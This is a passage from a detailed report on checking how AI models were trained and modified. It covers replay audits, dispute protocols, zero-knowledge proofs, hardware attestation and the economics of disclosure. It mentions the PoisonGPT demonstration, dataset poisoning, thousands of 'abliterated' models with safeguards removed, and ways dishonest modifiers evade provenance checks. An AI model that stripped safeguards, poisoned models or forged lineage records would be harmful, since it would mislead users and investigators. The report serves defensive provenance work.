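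The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a stage many current language models go through, where the training data don't exist until the model produces them. The verifier sees everything the company would like to keep private, so the check is suited to a trusted auditor, who would then have to tell everyone else the result.

### Recording how the numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to repeat training exactly on different GPUs without forcing the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last few digits, so rounding should erase them.

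Rounding removes nearly all the small differences between GPUs' results, but it enlarges a difference that straddles a rounding boundary. If values are rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on another becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a value falls close to a boundary, and an auditor whose own value is also close copies that decision.

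With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for a 23-million-parameter image model and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. Almost all of the log went unused because the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step, but nobody could predict which corrections would be needed.

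Because the weights match exactly, the auditor can compare hashes and doesn't need a tolerance. A dishonest trainer has some influence over the rounding decisions, but according to Srivastava and colleagues, this lets it choose only among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced. They say the effects need more study.

The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run. That could suit F, since fine-tuning is fairly cheap, but cost is again a problem for a large base model. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines to future work.

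### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

If an auditor retrains the model and gets different weights from the trainer's, either of them could have made a mistake or lied. A judge or customer can't retrain the model to find out, but dispute protocols let someone with little computing power decide between them.

Each side hashes its checkpoints and combines the hashes in a tree, so that the top hash depends on all the others. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes down the tree, level by level, until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Each comparison halves the search, so a run of 85,000 steps would take about 17 comparisons.

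A single training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to rerun. In the protocol of Arun and colleagues, the two sides then search through the step's individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, for the first one where they started with the same inputs but reported different outputs. The referee carries out that operation to see who was wrong, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

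To let others check a claim about training, trainers can save occasional checkpoints instead of every step, then repeat only the disputed stretch in finer detail. With 20 checkpoints, they re-run less than 6% of the training. Saving 100 reduces that to about 1%, but storing them takes a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The referee will accept the right weights if at least one of the trainers is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, they will report the same result and there will be no dispute. The method takes at least twice the compute, because two parties have to do the training. They also need reproducible arithmetic, or every dispute will come down to rounding differences.

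*TAO* (2025) avoids the need for reproducible arithmetic by giving each operation its own tolerance. Once the two sides have found the operation they disagree on, the protocol settles the dispute using a mathematical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes using error levels measured on real hardware. Tolerances for single operations can be much narrower than a tolerance for a whole segment of training, but some judgement is still required.

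These protocols suit a customer who has paid a cloud company to train a model and can afford to hire a second company to repeat the training. It is less clear who would pay to repeat the work of a hobbyist who gives models away.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every method so far requires the company to show its support tickets to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof would let it keep them private. The company first publishes commitments to the tickets and to F's weights. A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it. The company then produces a proof that running the stated training procedure on the committed tickets gives the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the tickets.

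Commitments also let auditors ask questions later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which an auditor can ask the developer to compute a function of the committed data or weights and prove that the answer is correct. For example, an auditor might ask whether the tickets include any from a particular customer.

The obstacle is the work of producing the proof, which Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 to be at least 10,000 times that of the computation itself. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. Srivastava's method, which records rounding, took 6 seconds to train and audit the same step.

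Fine-tuning with an adapter is a more promising case, because only a small set of extra weights changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, with 2,048 tokens of text, proving each step takes 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps with the small adapter would take about 47 hours. A laptop could then check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. If those figures hold up, a company with private data and a modest fine-tuning job could use this method now.

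Proving the full training of a large model is still a long way off. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for fourteen configurations of well-known language models, including Llama and Qwen2.5. The estimates are for a batch of one 512-token sequence, and were made by measuring individual operations on artificial data and adding them up according to each model's size. A typical step in Gensyn's run processed about 9,000 times as much text, and the run had tens of thousands of steps.

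Proving that a model was run correctly is slow, even though it is much easier than proving how the model was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rate of 57.1 tokens per minute for a model with 270 million parameters on an ordinary processor. At that rate, one machine would need about 13,000 years to process 400 billion tokens.

A valid proof shows that F came from the committed data, but "support tickets" is just the company's label for them. Since the data are hidden, nobody can inspect them for anything odd.

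### What each check can establish

Nearly all of these methods require the laboratory to prepare, usually by keeping records during training. If it trained B without saving the checkpoints, data order and seeds, no auditor can recover them from the finished weights.

| Method | What the verifier must see | Cost | What a passing check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Data, code, settings, checkpoints or step hashes | Training 5 to 7 times slower in Gensyn's run, plus the replay | The replayed steps used exactly the declared data and settings |
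| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings, data for the sampled segments | Re-running the samples | The sampled segments are close to what honest training would give |
| Proof-of-training-data | All data, code, settings and checkpoints | About 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs | The model probably trained on most of the declared data, without large additions |
| Replay with recorded rounding | Data, code, settings, rounding log | The whole run again, with each side taking 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as usual | The declared data and settings produced these weights |
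| Dispute protocol | For the referee, hashes and one operation | At least two training runs | The accepted weights are correct, if at least one trainer was honest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments and the proof | From seconds per step for an adapter to impractical for a large model | The stated procedure turned the committed data into the committed weights |

Each of these checks covers only one set of weights, so none can rule out undeclared training afterwards. The company could pass any of them with F, then train a copy further on undisclosed data and publish that copy under the same name. The new files' hashes would differ from those the auditor checked but, as with a failed signature check, the mismatch wouldn't show whether somebody had retrained F or only quantized it.

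## Can training be recorded as it happens, in a way others can check?

The company could also let an observer watch the fine-tuning of F. The observer records which model, data and code go in, hashes the weights that come out, and signs the record. A customer then only has to check a signature and a few hashes, however long the training took.

The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that a developer can publish its code, data and methods without giving outsiders anything that links them to a particular set of weights. A signed record provides that link, provided that the observer recording the training is honest and saw everything. The observer could be the company itself, a cloud service, a neutral platform or a processor, and the customer has to trust a different party in each case.

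### SLSA's levels, applied to a training run

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework that grades how hard it is to forge the record of a software build. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels for software packages, but they also apply fairly directly to training if the base model, data and training script count as the inputs and the weights as the product.

| Level | What SLSA requires | What this would mean for F |
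|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No record |
| 1 | The build platform automatically records who built the package, how, and from what main inputs | The company's training system writes a file that names B, the tickets and the script |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates the record and signs it | The cloud service that ran the fine-tuning signs the file |
| 3 | The platform also keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps | The company's script can't reach the key or affect another customer's job |

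A Level 1 record helps an honest company that has forgotten which version of B it used, but SLSA calls such a record "trivial to bypass or forge". Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack. The attack may be easy, but having to carry it out is enough to deter an employee who could lose their job over it.

The Level 3 rule about the signing key is important for training because a training script is usually ordinary Python that the customer wrote. If the script could read the platform's key, it could sign a record of a run that never happened.

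### A platform that does the training itself

*AIBoMGen*, a prototype from Ghent University, avoids this problem by not running the customer's code at all. The customer submits a model, a dataset and some settings, and the platform does the rest:

1. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, a machine that the platform manages.
2. The worker downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container, using a training program that the platform's operator has approved.
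3. It records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs and lists them in an in-toto link, a signed file that records what went into a step and what came out.
5. It writes a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to the link, signs it, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

Every job follows the same workflow, so a customer can't train a model on the platform without producing the record. Anyone who receives the model can upload the AIBOM to check its signature and link, or check a single file against its recorded hash.

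In tests, training took from 13 seconds for 5 passes over the data to 231 seconds for 100. Producing the AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds in every test, about 3% of the shortest training time and less than 0.2% of the longest. These were small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing a large language model and its data would take longer, but training time would grow far more.

The main drawback is that developers can't run their own training code and are limited to classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. The company couldn't make F on the platform because F is a language model. The researchers accept the ban on custom code because code running on a worker could bypass the recording or falsify the AIBOM. They suggest that a consumer protection agency could back such a platform, although they don't consider the prototype ready for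 production.

Even the fixed workflow has a weak point, because customers supply the starting model and some model file formats can contain executable code. The platform loads these files in a restricted mode inside the container, and the researchers recommend moving to a format that can't hold code. The platform checks that a dataset is well formed, but not whether someone has poisoned it with examples that teach the model something harmful.

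One platform key currently signs every record. For a production version, the researchers suggest that each organisation could hold its own signing key. This would limit the damage from a stolen key, but if the company could sign F's record by itself, the customer would again have to trust the company, so the platform would need to sign the record too.

### Signed statements without an observer

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trusted AI Bill of Materials, with separate records for datasets, training code, weights, configurations and finished systems. Whoever is responsible for each item hashes it and signs its record, and no neutral party observes the training. The records refer to one another, so a customer can start from the system they are running and work back to the weights, the training code and each dataset.

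This suits a product with many suppliers, because different organisations may collect the data, train the model and run it. It also helps with searches like the one for Log4j. If somebody finds a flaw in a training library, its owner can follow the links to every system trained with it.

Safronov and colleagues list data poisoning among the problems that TAIBOM can detect. Its hashes would reveal changes made to a dataset after the provider signed it, but a dataset poisoned before signing would pass. They acknowledge that the scheme assumes data providers and signers are trustworthy, and they leave open how to withdraw signatures that depend on a component later found to be compromised.

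For very large datasets, the researchers suggest signing hashes of sampled blocks instead of a hash of the whole dataset. That saves time, but a change outside the sampled blocks would go unnoticed.

The TAIBOM paper's comparison with existing formats is somewhat unfair to SPDX. The paper says SPDX cannot express a dataset's role, such as training or testing, but SPDX 3.0 has the trainedOn and testedOn relationships for this. TAIBOM's actual addition is a requirement to sign the individual pieces. The link between F's weights and the tickets is still a claim by the company, which could sign a false one.

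### How a processor signs a record

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it ran. It lets a company run its training program on a computer rented from a stranger and get a record that neither can easily forge.

Intel's version for whole virtual machines is called TDX. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system on it for recording what happens to language models. Fine-tuning F would go like this:

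1. The server loads a virtual machine that contains the training program. The processor hashes its contents before starting it, and this hash is called a measurement.
2. The virtual machine reads in B, the tickets and the settings, and hashes each of them.
3. It fine-tunes B and hashes the resulting weights.
4. It gives the processor the name of the operation, all these hashes, and a challenge, which is a value chosen by the person who asked for the record. The challenge stops anyone from presenting an old record as a new one.
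5. The processor puts this information and the measurement into a report, and adds a code that shows whether anyone has altered the report.
6. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report. The signed result is called a quote.

The server's owner passes the report from the processor to the quoting enclave, but any change along the way would make the check fail. A customer who receives the quote verifies the signature, looks up the measurement, and compares the hashes with those of B and F, without needing to see the tickets.

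The measurement identifies the training program but doesn't show that the program's reports are true. A program that reported using the tickets when it hadn't would still get a valid quote. Someone therefore has to read the code and vouch for its measurement. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a list of approved programs and the claims each one may make.

Hardware-backed recording can help rule out undeclared training data, which is a large advantage over checking afterwards. Choi and colleagues' tests could confirm that a model had trained on declared data, but they missed small undeclared additions. In Laminator, the protected program can open only the files on a list, and the processor includes that list in its measurement. If every file on the list has a recorded hash, the record supports the claim that the model was trained on those files and nothing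 else. The list can also include files exempt from hashing, so a verifier has to check for those.

### What has been tried

Laminator uses SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program. Its training record links the hashes of the finished model, its architecture, the dataset and the settings. Other records can cover any property that a Python script can compute, such as the model's accuracy or the proportion of women in a dataset. For facts that no script can compute, such as where the data came from, Laminator accepts a signed certificate from an outside organisation.

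Duddu and colleagues tested six small models, with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. Recording added at most 0.32% to the training time, but the training was already very slow. Everything ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU, and a text model with fewer than 2 million parameters took about 59 hours to train.

AICert, from the startup Mithril Security, relies instead on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes of a computer's software as the computer starts. The company's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes how AICert starts a cloud machine from a fixed public image, stores hashes of the inputs, fine-tunes the model, stores hashes of the outputs, and requests a signed quote covering all the hashes. AICert's software then checks the machine's setup automatically, but users have to compare the input and output hashes by hand.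 Some of these are SHA-1 hashes, which are weaker than SHA-256 because researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

Mithril built AICert after its PoisonGPT demonstration, in which it altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. A certificate, like a signature, would have protected only users who required one from the original developer.

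The company's *AICert tech overview* states that AICert can certify only that a specific piece of code ran on some data. Millet goes too far in *AICert v1.0* by claiming that the tool lets developers prove they didn't train on copyrighted or biased data. A hash doesn't reveal what a file contains, so somebody would still have to inspect the data. The prototype also covers only fine-tuning, so a certificate for F wouldn't show what B was trained on.

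In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs try to connect the records of different steps. Their system runs each step in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and writes the result as a C2PA manifest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of how photographs and videos were made and edited. A manifest can similarly list the hashes, signatures, times and hardware evidence for each change to a model as it passes from one modifier to another. The researchers had to write their own library to create the manifests because existing tools handled models poorly.

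Atlas stores the manifests in a modified version of Rekor, the log that Sigstore uses for signatures, so a user who gets a model without its manifest can look for one there. The researchers fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a search-ranking model built on base models with about 2 billion parameters. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas, though they call these results preliminary.

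### GPUs, and training on many machines

A TEE on the main processor doesn't automatically cover the GPU, where nearly all language model training happens. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential computing mode for this purpose. The GPU and the virtual machine set up keys for a secure channel, and the GPU issues a signed token describing its firmware and configuration. Chantasantitam and colleagues include this token in the record so that a verifier can check both chips.

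They also had to deal with datasets too large for protected memory. If the data stay on an ordinary disk, the server's owner could change them after the virtual machine has hashed them but before it trains on them. The system therefore hashes each item at the moment it reads it. Training programs usually read data in random order, so it combines the hashes by multiplication, where order makes no difference:

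hash of the dataset = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Here dᵢ is the item at position i, h turns the item and its position into a number, and the multiplication uses a finite set of numbers so the result stays a fixed size. If three items had the values 3, 5 and 7 and the arithmetic wrapped round at 11, the result would be 6 in any order. Including the position stops the server's owner from quietly supplying one item in place of another.

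Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but hashing items one at a time can add much more. Calculating statistics for BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, took 577 minutes instead of 332. That is a 74% increase, though the paper gives it as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the new total. With the whole dataset in protected memory, the same task took only a few seconds longer than usual. That would work for F's support tickets, which would easily fit in memory, but not for the text used to train a large base model.

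The tests covered training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuning adapters for three models with up to 8 billion parameters. All of them used a single H100, which is enough for a job like F but far less than training a large base model requires. Even Gensyn's model, with 1.6 billion parameters, used a cluster of 48 GPUs.

Training on several machines adds a problem, because they constantly exchange and combine results. Commonly, each GPU computes an update from its own share of the data, and the cluster averages the updates. If only one of 48 GPUs were unattested, its operator could feed it undeclared data that would account for about 2% of each averaged update. The machines therefore need to verify one another and protect the traffic between them. Spoczynski and colleagues left this to future work in 2025, and the 2026 tests of *PAL\*M* did not cover it.

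### Who has to be trusted

| System | Largest test | Time added by recording | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Small TensorFlow jobs | Under 0.4 seconds per job | The platform's operator |
| TAIBOM | No performance test | Not measured | Everyone who signs a record |
| Laminator | 14.7 million parameters, no GPU | Up to 0.32% | Intel, and whoever approved the program |
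| AICert | Fine-tuning prototype | Not stated | The cloud provider and Mithril's code |
| Atlas | Base models of about 2 billion parameters | Under 8%, preliminary | Intel, and whoever runs the log and the verification service |
| PAL\*M | 8 billion parameters, one GPU | Under 11% for common operations | Intel and NVIDIA, and whoever approved the program |

The figures for Laminator and PAL\*M compare a recorded run with an unrecorded run in the same protected environment, so they exclude the overhead of the environment itself. Earlier work cited by Spoczynski and colleagues puts that overhead at under 10% for models such as Llama 2.

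*AIBoMGen* argues against depending on TEEs because they tie users to particular hardware and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them. A leaked attestation key would be much worse for provenance than a leaked training file, because its holder could sign quotes for training that never took place.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security claims. That is reasonable if the company rents a server, because the cloud provider has little to gain from a false record of F. If the company owns the server, it has both a motive to cheat and physical access to the machine. A quote from a reputable cloud provider's hardware is therefore probably stronger evidence than the same quote from the company's own hardware.

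### What the observer cannot see

An observer can record that the company trained F on a file with a certain hash and the label "support tickets". Nobody can tell from the file whether the customers agreed to this use of their messages, which is a question of contracts and privacy law. The outside certificates in Laminator could help, but they would rely on a person or organisation having checked.

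Poisoned data would pass this check too, as it would in an exact replay. But an investigator who later found false answers among the tickets could use the record to establish that F was trained on that exact file.

Like checks made afterwards, the record does not show later changes to the weights. It also covers only one run. The company could run the recorded training ten times and publish only the model it liked best, with that model's quote, and the customer would not know about the other nine.

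### Where the chain breaks

Records of separate steps can form a chain. Suppose a model passes through versions M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, and the record of each step contains the hash of the model that went in and the hash of the model that came out. The records join up if

output hash of step i = input hash of step i + 1

for every step. Atlas also puts the hash of each input's record inside the next record, so nobody can later substitute a different history. A verifier starts with the newest model and works backwards, as far as their own policy requires.

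The laboratory is well placed to start such a chain for B because it controls the machines and the training software. For now, its record would probably rely on a signature from its own training platform, since nobody in these tests attested a whole cluster in hardware. F is technically easier because it could be fine-tuned on one rented H100. The company could then obtain an attestation quote that includes B's hash, if it thought customers cared enough to justify the effort.

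An honest volunteer could do the same for B-4bit, the quantized copy of B. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can record quantization as well as training, so a quote could tie B-4bit directly to the laboratory's files, and users would no longer have to take the conversion on trust.

The pseudonymous modifier made Q at home, with nobody watching. Now suppose that a second company fine-tunes Q in a TEE and publishes the result as R, with a valid quote. A customer checks it:

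| Model | Record of how it was made | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| R | Valid quote | R came from Q and a known dataset |
| Q | None | Nothing, so the search stops |
| F | Valid quote | Never reached |
| B | Signed training record | Never reached |

The records for F and B are as good as before, but nothing links Q to them. This can happen even if the modifier hid nothing. Quantizing F on a laptop without recording the conversion would break the chain in the same way.

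Maruseac (2025) hopes people will be able to search such records to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset. If the poisoned data were the company's tickets, the search would find F but miss Q and R.

R's quote is still useful if R has a fault that Q lacks, because the second company introduced the fault and the quote shows which data and program that company used. If Q has the fault too, investigators have to look into earlier history that nobody recorded.

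A valid quote can also make a model look better documented than it is. The modifier could rent a protected machine, run one harmless operation on Q, and publish the output with a genuine quote from Intel's hardware. Everything in the quote would be true, but the entry for the input model would be the hash of a file nobody can trace.

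## What happens when a modifier leaves the record out?

The pseudonymous modifier who made Q uploaded a folder of weights with nothing in it to connect Q with F or B. They didn't have to forge a signature or fool an auditor to do this.

Leaving out the records takes no skill, because the model runs without them. Storing them in the weight file would prevent some accidental omissions, but anyone who can rewrite the weights can also rewrite the records.

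The laboratory's signature fails on any altered copy of B, so even an honest modifier has good reason to delete it. They then have to write and sign a new record, but a careless or dishonest modifier can release the model without one. A user who finds no signature can't tell which kind of modifier made the model.

### Why records go missing

Carelessness probably explains most of the gaps, since documentation is thin across model hubs. Later users may not notice them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed licences from datasets through models to applications. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains (39%), an unknown licence upstream became a definite one downstream. A publisher who has to pick a licence from a menu may choose a familiar one, such as MIT, without meaning to deceive anyone, and the next user then has no reason to check where it came from.

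Other gaps arise when third parties repackage a model, usually by quantizing it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models without safeguards, the AI security company 10a Labs found that one account made 2,905 of the 8,164 repackaged copies, using a partly automated process and taking requests from the public. Such an account can pass on the records it finds, but it can't supply what the original modifier never wrote. If the original page later disappears, a copy's base_model entry points to nothing.

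A modifier may also want to hide a licence breach. Laufer and colleagues found that when derivatives of Google's Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which lack Gemma's restrictions on use. Anyone who knows Gemma's terms can spot the conflict if the model's page lists Gemma as the base and MIT as the licence, but not if the page leaves out the base. The researchers could compare licences only where a derivative declared its parent, so the modifiers they studied made the change openly, which looks more like misunderstanding or indifference than concealment. Nobody knows how many other modifiers changed the licence and left out the parent as well.

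Modifiers have little reason to fear the consequences. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 0.4% of applications kept the obligations in the AI-specific licences of the models they used. The obligations can also be unclear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists models trained on another model's outputs as possible derivative works. A modifier who trained a new model on B's answers might honestly believe there was no base model to declare.

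The remaining motives are to pass off somebody else's model as one's own and to publish a model after removing its safeguards. A modifier with the first motive leaves the base model out of the record, while one with the second usually leaves out their own identity.

### Composer 2 and Llama3-V

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. In its announcement, Cursor attributed the model's performance to further training but didn't mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed within days that it had used Kimi K2.5.

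Accounts of the discovery differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. AI Productivity names a developer, Fynn So, who inspected the requests Cursor's software sent and found a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5". If that account is right, Cursor could have avoided discovery by renaming the model internally. It had not published Composer 2's weights, so outsiders couldn't compare them with Kimi's.

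It is less clear that Cursor broke a licence. AI Productivity reports that Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name prominently, and Cursor has more than a million daily users. But according to The Decoder, Cursor got its commercial licence through another company, Fireworks, and the terms of that arrangement could differ.

Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. The company later described its method in a paper, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company used the same method for Composer 2.5. The affair embarrassed Cursor somewhat, but the company kept selling models made this way.

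Llama3-V was a smaller project with a similar omission. On 29 May 2024 three authors, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced a model that could interpret images. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* recounts their claim that it cost under $500 to train and performed about as well as leading commercial models. The claims attracted scrutiny, and several people noticed similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. One GitHub user described them in a long post.

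The best evidence came from unpublished data. Researchers at Tsinghua had scanned the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, and annotated them word by word. In SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua explains that Llama3-V could read the slips, although the team had never released this data, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Two models might share an architecture by coincidence, but shared errors on private data are very hard to explain that way.

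The two Stanford students apologised on 3 June, five days after the launch. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that they said the third author had written the code and had not answered when they asked for the training code and proof of originality. A record made during training could have shown them whether the model was original before they put their names to it. The team took down its references to Llama3-V, and the director of Stanford's AI laboratory condemned the plagiarism.

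In both cases the developers had made prominent claims under their own names, which gave other people a reason to investigate and someone to confront. Q's modifier made no such claims and has no public name. We also can't estimate from these two cases how often developers hide a base model, because we know only about those who failed to keep it hidden. When the weights are public, comparing them can sometimes reveal a base model without a lucky clue.

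### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers usually train their models to refuse some harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that this could help malicious users, although many people lack the skill or motive to do it.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, written for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that somebody has removed the safeguards.

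Academic and industry counts are similar in size, though they measure different things. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models without safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus the 8,164 repackaged copies. Including the copies more than triples the count. 10a Labs also cites two 2025 studies: Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 models, and Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000.

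10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the growth is too large to be only a sorting error. Modifiers published about 89 original models a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates the process appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

These modifiers are surprisingly open about lineage. 10a Labs was unable to determine the origin of the base model for just 6.3% of the entries in its dataset, mostly repackaged models with invented names. Across the whole hub, about 70% of models declare no base model in their metadata. The comparison is rough because 10a Labs could also identify a base from a model's name. Still, the difference makes sense, because people look for a version of a particular well-known model without its safeguards, so modifiers put that model's name in the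 title.

A bill of materials for such a model would therefore repeat what is already clear from its page. The missing fact is usually who made it. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that several other models without safeguards were still available under the same username in November, including one updated a few days earlier. Users can tell from the username that these models came from the same account, but not who is behind it. Of the accounts that produced original models, 61% had published only one, so there were no other models to connect it to.

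A missing name isn't evidence of bad intent. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub applications using such models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A security researcher and a fraudster might want the same model, and either might prefer to stay anonymous.

### Could silence become a warning?

The strongest argument for voluntary records is that they can work even if some modifiers are dishonest. If honest publishers disclose, users will begin to treat a missing record as a reason to distrust the publisher. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave well-known versions of the argument in 1981.

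Suppose five publishers have models that users would score from 1 to 5 if they knew the models' histories. Each publisher can prove its score or say nothing, but can't lie. Users assume that a silent publisher has the average score of all the silent ones.

| Still silent | Score users assume | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
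| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The best publishers disclose so that users don't assume their models are only average. This lowers the average among the publishers who haven't disclosed, so the best of those disclose too, and so on until only the worst stay silent and users know it. If model hubs worked like this, nobody would need to catch Q's modifier, because users would treat Q as the worst kind of model.

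*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence from several industries and concludes that unravelling often does not occur in practice. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) gives the example of restaurants that didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it. The argument for unravelling depends on four conditions, all of which are hard to meet on model hubs.

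**Disclosure must cost little.** If disclosure costs c, a publisher with score q discloses only when

q − c > the score users assume for silent publishers

If disclosing lowers a publisher's payoff by 0.6, the publisher with score 2 gets 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent. Unravelling stops there, and users can no longer tell a publisher with score 1 from one with score 2. Software can generate an AIBOM quickly, so most of the loss comes from what the record would reveal. For Cursor, naming Kimi meant admitting that it had not built its own model from scratch, which The Decoder considers the most likely reason for its silence. A hobbyist may decide that disclosure isn't worth even ten minutes, since they earn nothing from extra downloads.

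The table also assumes that all users agree on what makes a good model. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when customers want different things, a high-quality firm may stay silent even when disclosure is free. This applies to models because some people seek out a model without safeguards while others avoid it, and some companies will not use a base model from a particular country however well it performs.

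**Users must notice that a record is missing and draw the right conclusion.** Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people do this kind of reasoning in a laboratory experiment with 324 participants. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one.

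Players with a 4 or 5 revealed their number more than 90% of the time, but those with a 2 did so only 44.5% of the time. The theory predicts that players who see no number should guess 1, but they guessed about 2.3 on average, so players with low numbers benefited from hiding them. In a version with numbers up to 10, the average guess for hidden numbers was 3.4, while the true average was 2.6. When players learned the true number after every round of the original game, the average guess fell to 1.9.

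Users of models rarely get that kind of feedback. A developer who builds on Q and finds that it runs well learns nothing about its origin, and may never find out that the missing record concealed something. Many downloads also happen automatically, and a program won't flag a missing record unless somebody has written a rule to check for one.

Users must be able to verify the records. In the experiment, players could hide a number but couldn't lie about it, whereas a modifier can leave out the record or falsify it, and can sign the false version. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* points out that a model described on its card as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another.

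This is the most serious of the four problems, because treating an undeclared parent as suspicious could make things worse. If users began to reject models without a declared parent, Q's modifier could name a harmless public model instead of F. An investigator would then start with a false lead, which is worse than having none. Voluntary disclosure works much better for facts anyone can check, such as a file's hash.

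The original argument assumes that every seller knows the quality of what they sell. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers don't know, those with something to hide can stay silent and pass for uninformed. On a model hub, modifiers with something to hide can likewise pass for careless or poorly informed ones. The argument therefore holds only if few modifiers leave the record out through carelessness or ignorance.

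Suppose one publisher in 100 deliberately hides a model's parent. If 70 in 100 declare no parent, roughly the current figure, the chance that any one of those 70 is hiding a parent is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. A user who refused all 70 models would reject many harmless ones. If only five publishers in 100 declared no parent, the chance would be 1 in 5, and refusing their models would be much more reasonable.

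Photographs have the same problem. A screenshot doesn't keep an image's signed C2PA record, and many websites discard such data when they resize an upload. Most genuine pictures online have no record either, so a missing record is poor evidence of a fake. The problem is in some ways worse for models, because a person can often recognise a photograph that has lost its record by comparing it with the original, but Q's files don't visibly resemble B's.

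The argument is stronger in a small market where nearly everyone discloses. If a bank buys models from ten suppliers and nine provide signed records, it will probably ask the tenth supplier why it hasn't. The bank can also demand evidence and stop buying. Someone who downloads Q for free has no such relationship with whoever modified it.

### Starting again under a new name

Even if users learned to distrust an account that left out records or published false ones, its owner could open another. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem mathematically in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

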